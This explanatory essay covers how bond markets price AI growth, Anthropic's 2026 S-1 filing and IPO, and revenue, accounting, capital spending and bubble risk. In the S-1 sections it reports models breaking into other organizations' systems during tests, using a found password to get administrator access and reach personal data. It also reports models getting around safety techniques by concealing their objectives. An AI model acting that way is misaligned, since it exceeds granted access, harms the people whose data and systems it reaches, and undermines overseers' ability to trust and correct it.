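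Rich people's saving could have a similar effect. If AI makes shareholders richer and they save most of the extra money, they will put some of it into government bonds, which would lower yields. In this account, which Andrews and Farboodi take from the economist Ricardo Caballero, ordinary people may become better off too. The account could also help explain why AI companies' valuations stay high, since low interest rates make distant profits worth more.

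A third possibility is that AI makes the American government a safer borrower. In *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, Lustig, Kung and Paron point out that faster growth raises tax revenue much more than spending. Using official budget figures, they report that if productivity growth were 0.1 points a year slower for a decade, the government would lose $572 billion in revenue but its mandatory spending would fall by only $43 billion. They estimate that 0.1 points of extra growth would lower yields by about 70 basis points if investors fully took it into account.

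The ten-year yield fell by 6.6 basis points over three days around the 17 releases they examined. They estimate that an upgrade of about 0.01 points in expected growth would be enough to explain this. In Andrews and Farboodi's simple model, a similar fall implies a downgrade of 0.049 points, so the two interpretations differ on whether investors became more or less optimistic.

The evidence that investors came to see American government debt as safer is mixed. The price of insurance against a default changed little around the releases, though one would expect it to have fallen. Yields fell on corporate bonds as well as government bonds. Lustig and colleagues' explanation would work mainly through the extra return on long bonds, which fits the larger part of the fall that Christensen and Rudebusch found, but not the smaller part due to a lower natural rate. Investors would also have to trust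 Congress not to give the money away. Lustig and colleagues note that the tax cuts of 2001 and 2003 quickly used up the surpluses of the late 1990s.

PIMCO suggests that AI may lower real interest rates for some years, as people save more out of caution and the budget outlook improves, while still raising growth in the long run. If so, a fund manager who buys government bonds after an impressive model release may be optimistic about AI.

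### Central banks and impatient traders

Traders may also be predicting how central banks will react to AI. Kevin Warsh, who now chairs the Federal Reserve, expects AI to hold down inflation by making production cheaper. A trader who expects the Fed to act on that view might buy bonds after a strong AI model release, whatever her own view of growth. Fed governor Michael Barr has argued that AI will instead require higher rates, because it will increase investment and reduce saving.

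Warsh wasn't yet chair when any of the releases in these studies happened, so investors can't have been reacting to his decisions. He may also be wrong. The Overshoot, an economics newsletter, concludes from the 1990s that if new technology makes investment more profitable, real rates might have to rise by more than the fall in expected inflation.

The rise in the natural rate also isn't explained by investors waiting for the Fed to interpret news about AI before they react. Christensen and Rudebusch reasoned that if investors did this, the rise should have appeared around the Fed's meetings, when most of the decline in yields before 2020 took place. They found that estimates of the natural rate had instead fallen slightly around meetings since 2020.

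Other objections concern whether bond prices reflect investors' long-run beliefs. Suppose a trader is convinced that AI will push real yields to 10 percent by 2032. She can short long-term bonds, but she runs the same risk as people who short AI shares. If yields first fall by half a percentage point, a 30-year bond that pays everything at the end gains about 16 percent, and she may lose her job long before she is proved right. So it makes more sense for her to predict what other traders will do next month.

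Betting on extinction is even harder, because the bet pays off only if other investors become alarmed while there is still time to spend the winnings. Ordinary people can't do much to correct the price either. Someone sure that AI will make her rich in 2035 would like to borrow against that wealth today, but no bank would accept it as collateral.

These obstacles make bond prices an imperfect guide to what investors expect, but the prices are still informative. Pension funds and insurance companies hold bonds for decades, and wealthy people who expect explosive growth can save less. If investors with a lot of money were confident that growth would reach 30 percent within ten years, it would be surprising if real yields stayed near 3 percent.

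### Taking AI seriously without expecting an explosion

The two main studies define "transformative" differently, which makes their conclusions sound more contradictory than they are. Chow and colleagues use it to mean growth above 30 percent or extinction, while Andrews and Farboodi include any AI with a large and lasting effect on living standards. An AI that added one percentage point to annual growth for 20 years would fall far short of the first study's growth threshold, but it might well meet the second study's definition, since it would leave people about a fifth richer than they would otherwise have been.

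A ten-basis-point move in yields around a model release suggests that investors changed their minds about something, but it is weak evidence of how much growth they expected beforehand. The level of real yields is better evidence of that, and it is compatible with quite strong beliefs about AI.

An investor might believe there is a 5 percent chance that AI will make savings worthless within ten years, a 45 percent chance that it will add half a point a year to growth, and a 50 percent chance that it will make no difference. With γ at 1, these beliefs would raise the ten-year real yield by only about three quarters of a point. She would have good reason to follow every model release and might trade on some. But AI's total effect on the yield would be smaller than the yield's rise over the past year, which has several other plausible causes.

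In March 2026, Halperin was still discussing why interest rates didn't reflect Silicon Valley's growth expectations (Mercatus Center, *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI*, 2026). That had hardly changed by December, three months after Jensen Huang declared that AGI was here. So far, investors who expected ordinary growth have been right, even though AI has improved faster than most forecasters predicted. But a ten-year bond bought today matures in late 2036, so most of the period its buyers are guessing about is still to come.

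## Company filings, revenue and the question of a bubble

Before selling shares to the American public, a company must describe its business in an S-1, a document filed with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Investors can later sue over its contents. Anthropic published an S-1 in October 2026. The accounts in it are good evidence that many businesses find AI useful enough to keep paying for it. The warnings about catastrophe that fill much of the document are weaker evidence than they sound. Neither the accounts nor the warnings can settle whether AI shares are overpriced, because that depends mostly on profits that companies may or may not earn in the 2030s.

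### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic expects "powerful AI" to be widely available within a few years. It defines this as systems that match or exceed the best human experts in most professional and scientific fields, work on complex tasks for long periods and can control laboratory equipment, according to Huxiu's *Anthropic递交338页S-1招股书 拟纳斯达克上市冲刺美国AI第一股* (2026). It also believes AI will change every part of the economy more than electricity or the internet did, ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026) reports.

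Anthropic says its models already write "a large and growing share" of its code and increasingly carry out its research, including safety research (Nolan, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, 2026). Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, interprets AI that improves AI as the core of the business plan, because Anthropic says it will lose to its rivals without it. Carpenter (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO statement*, quotes two of the dangers the company sees in this: a flaw in one model could pass to its successors, and Anthropic might notice only afterwards that its progress had sped up a lot.

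Anthropic also disclosed that four of its models had entered other organizations' real systems without permission during cybersecurity tests. In one case, a model used a password it had found to gain administrator access, then collected more credentials, changed settings and accessed somebody's personal information. Anthropic said it found no evidence that the models had pursued goals beyond their tasks or tried to evade oversight (Mills, *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, 2026).

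In the most widely quoted passage of its S-1, Anthropic writes that people inside and outside the company have raised concerns that advanced AI without proper safeguards could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10 and 25 percent. The passage reports only that people are concerned, so it would be just as true if he had said 0.1 percent. Mowshowitz complains that Anthropic mentions the subject briefly and only in the passive voice, and thinks the company is playing down the danger.

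### Why most risk factors are weak evidence

Buyers can sue if an S-1 misstates an important fact or leaves one out. Courts are also more likely to excuse an overly optimistic forecast if the company included clear warnings with it. Lawyers therefore list almost anything that could go wrong, however unlikely. If nearly every AI company would warn of catastrophe whether or not its models were dangerous, such a warning should barely change an investor's estimate of the danger.

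The length of the list isn't a good guide either. Anthropic's risk section has 69,800 words, more than four times the 15,600 in Meta's S-1. But the second longest risk section among the filings Mills compares, at 50,400 words, belongs to Quantinuum, which makes quantum computers, and few people think those are nearly as likely as AI to end civilization.

Specific statements about the past are stronger evidence because they can be false. Anthropic says its most capable models "have demonstrated" abilities that could meaningfully help someone develop chemical or biological weapons, and that its models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives. If tests had found neither, Anthropic would have given customers and regulators a false reason to worry and investors grounds to sue. American courts have let shareholders sue companies that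 described something as only possible when it had already happened, so lawyers have good reason to report known incidents outright. The four break-ins almost certainly happened, but nobody can tell how common such break-ins are without knowing how many tests were run.

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) carries the standard notice that neither the SEC nor any other regulator has passed judgment on its accuracy.

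Contracts are often better evidence of what a company's leaders believe than what they write about the future. Anthropic has agreed to spend more than $530 billion on computing services and equipment leases over the next eight to ten years, by Huxiu's count. Mowshowitz and Parekh put its total commitments at about $800 billion. Some of the agreements require minimum payments even if demand falls. These commitments are evidence that Anthropic's leaders expect demand for AI to grow enormously, but the leaders are risking less than it seems, because much of the loss will fall on the company's lenders, suppliers and new shareholders if they are wrong.

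### A case of false claims

Some people lie to investors about AI despite the threat of legal action. In April 2025, federal prosecutors in New York charged Albert Saniger, the founder of a shopping app called Nate, with fraud, and the SEC sued him. They alleged that he had raised more than $42 million by telling investors that AI completed customers' purchases. According to the prosecutors, the automation rate was effectively zero, and contract workers in the Philippines and elsewhere made the purchases by hand.

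Investors couldn't easily have discovered this by trying the app, because orders arrived whether software or a person had placed them. A frontier model is harder to fake, since anyone can buy access and test it as soon as it is released. The risk of this kind of fraud is therefore greatest among companies that use AI where customers can't see it, for instance to pick shares or screen job applicants, and charge for the result.

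### The share sale

Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq on November 19. The company sold 980 million shares at $83 each, according to Direct Message News' *Anthropic's prospectus warns of “existential risks to humanity.”* (2026). The sale raised $81.3 billion, beating the $75 billion record SpaceX set in June (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, 2026).

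| | Share price | Change from offer price | Value of the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offer | $83.00 | – | About $1.1 trillion |
| First trade | $111.50 | +34% | $1.5 trillion |
| First day's close | $97.17 | +17% | $1.3 trillion |

*Anthropic closes first day of public trading at $1.3tn valuation* (Bhuiyan, 2026) gives the closing value, and *Anthropic begins trading as a $1.5 trillion company* (Scripps News, 2026) gives the opening one. Both imply about 13.4 billion shares, and the value at the offer price is based on that count. *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut* (Constantin, 2026) reports an opening value of more than $2 trillion. That would require about 18 billion shares, so it presumably includes options and other rights to shares not yet issued.

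Anthropic's shares closed 17 percent above their offer price on the first day of trading, which is an ordinary gain. New American listings have risen by nearly a fifth on average on their first day since 1980, according to data collected by the economist Jay Ritter, because banks usually set the offer price a little low. *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (Stan, 2026) reports, though, that American share indexes closed at seven-month lows that day. However, investors had earlier talked of a $2 trillion valuation, according to *Anthropic Stock Sputters After Historic IPO* (Tangermann, 2026).

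Anthropic sold only about 7 percent of its shares, so the first day's price reflects the views of the people most eager to own them. Up to a fifth of the shares on offer were set aside for ordinary investors (Revell, *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO*, 2026).

Anthropic has to become far larger to be worth $1.3 trillion. Suppose its investors want a return of 10 percent a year, receive nothing for five years, and expect its cash flow to grow by 3 percent a year after that. The company would have to be worth $2.1 trillion after five years and generate about $147 billion of cash in the sixth. If it kept 30 cents of every dollar of revenue as cash, it would need revenue of about $490 billion that year, roughly seven times its recent pace.

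That isn't absurd for a company whose revenue in the first nine months of 2026 was seven times its revenue in all of 2025. Keeping 30 cents of every dollar may be harder, because OpenAI, Google and the makers of cheap open models compete for the same customers.

### How investors and critics read the warnings

The sale price can't show that investors disbelieved the warnings or didn't care about them, although some people drew that conclusion. A buyer who sees a 10 percent chance of human extinction has no reason to prefer a supermarket's shares to Anthropic's, because both would be worthless to her if it happened. The risk of a smaller disaster should affect the price much more. An accident that killed a thousand people could ruin Anthropic through lawsuits or a government ban and leave the supermarket unharmed.

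Some of the warnings about AI that preceded the share sale are hard to explain as advertising, which is how skeptics see them. In September, an Anthropic researcher resigned, warning that AI companies were "gambling with our lives", and a colleague put the chance of human extinction from AI above 10 percent (Semafor, *How do you price the end of the world?*, 2026). The State of AI argues that no bank preparing a huge share sale wants headlines like these, and that companies usually pay to suppress such messages. This argument seems right about the employees, who had little to gain from their warnings. It doesn't apply to the S-1, because the company has its own legal reasons to include warnings there.

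Other critics think Anthropic warned about the wrong things. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, objects that the company counts harm only if it might cost shareholders money. He found one passing mention of people relying too much on AI and none of workers losing their skills. An S-1 is a poor place to look for that kind of harm, because it may not reduce the company's revenue. For example, a hospital whose doctors slowly get worse at reading scans might be a very good customer.

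### Revenue as a test of usefulness

Revenue is stronger evidence than a survey or a benchmark score, because customers could have spent the money on something else. In the table, the yearly figures and those for the first half of 2026 are from the S-1, as reported by Huxiu. The later results are from CNBC, as quoted by Tsai (2026) in *Anthropic S-1*.

| Period | Anthropic's revenue | Growth from the period before |
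|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $41 million | – |
| 2024 | $386 million | 9-fold |
| 2025 | $4.6 billion | 12-fold |
| First quarter of 2026 | $4.7 billion | 132% |
| Second quarter of 2026 | $11.6 billion | 144% |
| Third quarter of 2026 | $17 billion | 47% |

(The percentages compare each quarter with the previous one.)

About 80 percent of the revenue in the first half of 2026 came from customers who pay by use. This is better evidence of actual use than subscription revenue, because a company may keep paying for yearly subscriptions that nobody uses. More than 11,900 customers were spending at least $100,000 a year, and about 250 of them at least $10 million. Existing customers were spending about nine times as much as before. This spending would be hard to explain if most businesses had found AI useless, as the famous claim about failed pilots suggested.

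Revenue can still overstate how useful AI is. Customers pay for every attempt, including those they throw away, and the bill doesn't include the hours staff spend checking the output. Some managers probably spend money on AI because they fear falling behind, and some start-ups are spending their investors' money. Anthropic's figures don't separate such spending from purchases that were worth the money.

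Revenue figures can also understate AI's value to customers. A firm that pays Anthropic $1,000 for work that used to cost $10,000 saves $9,000, which never appears in Anthropic's accounts. Better models can even reduce revenue. According to Anthropic, customers can complete a task with Opus 5.5 for about 40 percent less than with Opus 5. If they bought no more tasks than before, Anthropic's revenue from that work would fall by about 40 percent. They would have to buy about two thirds more to keep revenue level.

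Growth of 47 percent in a quarter would, if sustained, still multiply revenue almost fivefold in a year, but it was a sharp slowdown. Mowshowitz blames it mostly on Anthropic's products, because customers disliked several of its models that summer and were impressed by OpenAI's Astra. If he is right, the slowdown reflects competition and is weak evidence about demand for AI in general. But OpenAI's annualized revenue then stayed at about $50 billion for two months, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Fortune covered in *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating* (December 2026). OpenAI says it is growing rapidly. Two months is too short to tell a pause from the start of a plateau.

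### Losses that are mostly on paper

Anthropic reported a net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of 2026, but $72.4 billion of this was an accounting adjustment caused by the rise in the company's value. The total therefore doesn't prove that AI costs far more than it earns. Anthropic had borrowed money using convertible notes, which lenders can exchange for shares. Suppose a lender puts in $5 billion and can exchange it for 5 percent of a company worth $100 billion. If the company's value rises to $900 billion, the lender's claim is worth $45 billion, and the company has to record a $40 billion loss even though it has paid no cash.

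Tangermann therefore misjudged Anthropic when he cited its $42 billion loss in 2025 as evidence that its expenses far exceeded its revenue. About $34 billion of that loss was the same kind of adjustment. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic made an operating profit of $974 million. Its computing costs fell from 160 percent of revenue in 2025 to about half of revenue in the first six months of 2026.

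By its own adjusted measure, Anthropic made an operating profit of $1.6 billion in the first half of the year, but without the adjustments it made an operating loss of $693 million. The adjusted figure presumably leaves out shares the company gave to staff, which are a real cost to the other shareholders.

### Counting partner sales

The October correction to OpenAI's annualized revenue, from $70 billion to about $50 billion, came from how sales were counted, not from any change in its customers. According to *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*, from Axios, the higher figure counted sales through partners in full, as Anthropic does.

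Suppose a bank pays a cloud company $100 to use a laboratory's model, and the cloud company keeps $30 and passes on $70. Under gross counting, the laboratory reports $100 of revenue and $30 of costs. Under net counting, it reports $70 of revenue. It has $70 left in either case. Accountants are supposed to choose a method based on who controls the service before the customer receives it, and they can reasonably disagree about that.

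The choice of accounting method changes which company appears to be ahead. Anthropic's annualized third-quarter revenue was about $68 billion, well above OpenAI's $50 billion. But counted by Anthropic's method, OpenAI's was $70 billion, so the two were about level. Both OpenAI figures are valid, but only the second is comparable with Anthropic's.

The gross figure is arguably better for judging whether AI is useful, because it is closer to what customers chose to pay, but the net figure is better for judging what the company is worth. An investor who valued OpenAI at 20 times its revenue without knowing whether the revenue was gross or net could be wrong by $400 billion.

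A popular product can also lose a lot of money. OpenAI's revenue in the third quarter was $10 billion, almost three times as much as a year earlier, but it had an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (November 2026).

### What the spending has to earn

The largest bets on AI are capital expenditure, or spending on long-lived assets such as data centers and chips. For 2026, Amazon plans to spend about $220 billion, Alphabet up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion and Meta up to $145 billion, according to Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (October 2026). Together, the four companies plan to spend up to $740 billion, compared with about $410 billion in 2025.

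A standard loan formula gives a rough idea of what these assets have to earn:

yearly amount = spending × r / (1 − (1 + r)^−n)

Here r is the yearly return that the owners want and n is the number of years the assets last. With $740 billion of spending, a return of 10 percent and a life of five years, the companies would need to earn about $195 billion a year after electricity, staff and other running costs. If running costs took 40 percent of revenue, they would need about $325 billion of extra revenue a year.

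The answer depends heavily on how long the assets last.

| Assumption | Needed each year after running costs |
|---|---|
| Everything lasts three years | $298 billion |
| Everything lasts five years | $195 billion |
| Half lasts five years, half lasts 20 | $141 billion |

The last row is probably more realistic than the second, since buildings and power lines outlive chips. Some of the $740 billion is unrelated to AI, especially at Amazon, which also builds warehouses. The calculation leaves out taxes, which would raise the required amount, and covers only one year's spending. If the companies spent the same again in each of the next four years, the required amount in the fifth year would be about $976 billion.

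OpenAI and Anthropic's combined revenue, at nearly $120 billion a year, is not a very good comparison for these numbers. Much of it goes straight to the companies that rent them computers, which also have to cover their running costs from it. The four companies also sell AI services of their own and use AI to improve existing products. If better AI lets Meta show people advertisements they are slightly more likely to click on, the benefit appears as advertising revenue, and nobody outside the company can say how much of it came from AI. The $195 billion is therefore not obviously out of reach, but reaching $976 billion would take several more years of fast growth.

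### Warnings of a bubble

A bubble is a period when prices rise far above what future profits could justify, usually because buyers expect to resell at a higher price. In October 2025, the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned that the risk of a sharp fall in markets had increased and that share prices looked stretched, particularly for technology companies focused on AI. That month, 54 percent of the fund managers in Bank of America's regular survey said that AI shares were in a bubble, although on average they were keeping very little of their clients' money in cash. Many of them presumably expected to sell before prices fell. The accuracy of such warnings is hard to judge because they don't specify when a fall will happen.

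That autumn, Pierre-Olivier Gourinchas, the chief economist of the International Monetary Fund (IMF), told Reuters that the boom might end in a crash like the dot-com crash of 2000, but probably wouldn't cause a wider financial crisis, because companies weren't paying for it with debt. That is less reassuring now that they borrow heavily. By late October 2026, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle had committed to more than $3 trillion of future spending. The building boom had also pushed Alphabet and Meta into negative free cash flow, meaning that they spent more than their businesses brought in (The Next Web, *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out*, October 2026). The $3 trillion total includes leases of up to 30 years and some items unrelated to AI.

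In November 2025, Michael Burry, an investor who became famous for betting against American mortgages before the 2008 crisis, accused big technology companies of overstating their profits by overestimating how long their chips would last. A company that buys $90 billion of chips and spreads the cost over six years records a cost of $15 billion a year. If the chips are obsolete after three years, the true cost is $30 billion a year, and the company has overstated its yearly profit by $15 billion. Nvidia replied that customers were still using its older chips heavily. The shortage of computing power since then supports Nvidia's reply, because even an old chip earns money when there aren't enough new ones. If supply ever catches up with demand, Burry's criticism will become much stronger.

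Anthropic describes a similar danger in its S-1. Its customers can cut their use of AI quickly, but it can't cut many of its payments for computing. A laboratory with revenue of $100 billion, fixed computing payments of $60 billion and other costs of $30 billion would make a profit of $10 billion. If its customers cut their spending by a fifth and its costs stayed the same, it would lose $10 billion. Mills adds that missing some of its payments could also put Anthropic in default on other agreements.

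Another common complaint is that the same money is going around in a circle. Amazon has bought about $11 billion of Anthropic's notes and shares, and Anthropic has agreed to buy at least $110 billion of computing from Amazon. Google has bought about $10 billion of Anthropic's shares and will receive at least $114.5 billion from the company. Arrangements like these can make demand for Amazon's and Google's data centers look more independent than it is. They do much less to inflate Anthropic's revenue, which comes mainly from thousands of businesses that use its models. But if those businesses left, Amazon and Google would lose a large customer and much of the value of their investments at the same time.

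People who don't see a bubble can point to the same accounts. Many dot-com companies had hardly any revenue, while Anthropic took in $33 billion in nine months. Anthropic also says it has underestimated how much computing it would need, which would be surprising if data centers were standing empty. These are good reasons to think the demand is real, but they don't establish that prices are right.

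The economist Jason Furman's estimates in *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (November 2026) suggest that the wider economy has gained little so far. He finds that building data centers has raised American GDP by about 0.3 percent, or by about 0.6 percent when the effects of the boom in share prices are included. In an economy of roughly $30 trillion, 0.3 percent is about $90 billion, which is small next to what the companies are spending. Furman explains that most of the money goes to imports, such as chips, which add to GDP in the countries that make them. He calls the signs of higher productivity "debatable and not large".

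About half of Furman's 0.6 percent comes from people spending more because their shares have gone up. That half could disappear if AI shares fell, even if the models worked as well as before. The figures are also a poor measure of what AI can do, because they mostly reflect the cost of building data centers and little of what people will use them for.

### How investors lose money on a technology that succeeds

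In Britain in the 1840s, so many people bought railway shares that companies planned far more lines than passengers could pay for. Buyers often paid only a tenth of a share's price up front and owed the rest as construction went on, so many had to sell when those payments came due. Railway shares lost about two thirds of their value between 1845 and 1850. The railways themselves were a great success, and passengers kept using them long after the original investors had sold at a loss. According to Chakravorti, the modern prospectus, the part of an S-1 written for investors, developed in response to manias like this one.

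Internet stocks followed the same pattern. The Nasdaq index fell 78 percent between March 2000 and October 2002 and didn't pass its old peak until 2015, although internet use grew throughout. Cisco, which made the equipment that carried internet traffic, is probably the closest parallel to Nvidia. Its yearly revenue doubled from about $19 billion to $40 billion between 2000 and 2010, but its share price didn't return to its 2000 high until December 2025.

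Investors who bought Cisco shares in 2000 were right that the company would grow, but they paid for much more growth than it could deliver. Suppose a company's shares cost 200 times its yearly profit. If the profit doubles over ten years while the price falls to a more normal 15 times profit, the shares lose 85 percent of their value.

Amazon's shares fell by more than 90 percent after their peak in December 1999 and took about ten years to recover. Even an investor who had correctly foreseen that people would buy almost everything online, much of it from Amazon, could have waited that long to get her money back. Few people who bought internet shares in 1999 chose that well, and many of the companies they chose no longer exist.
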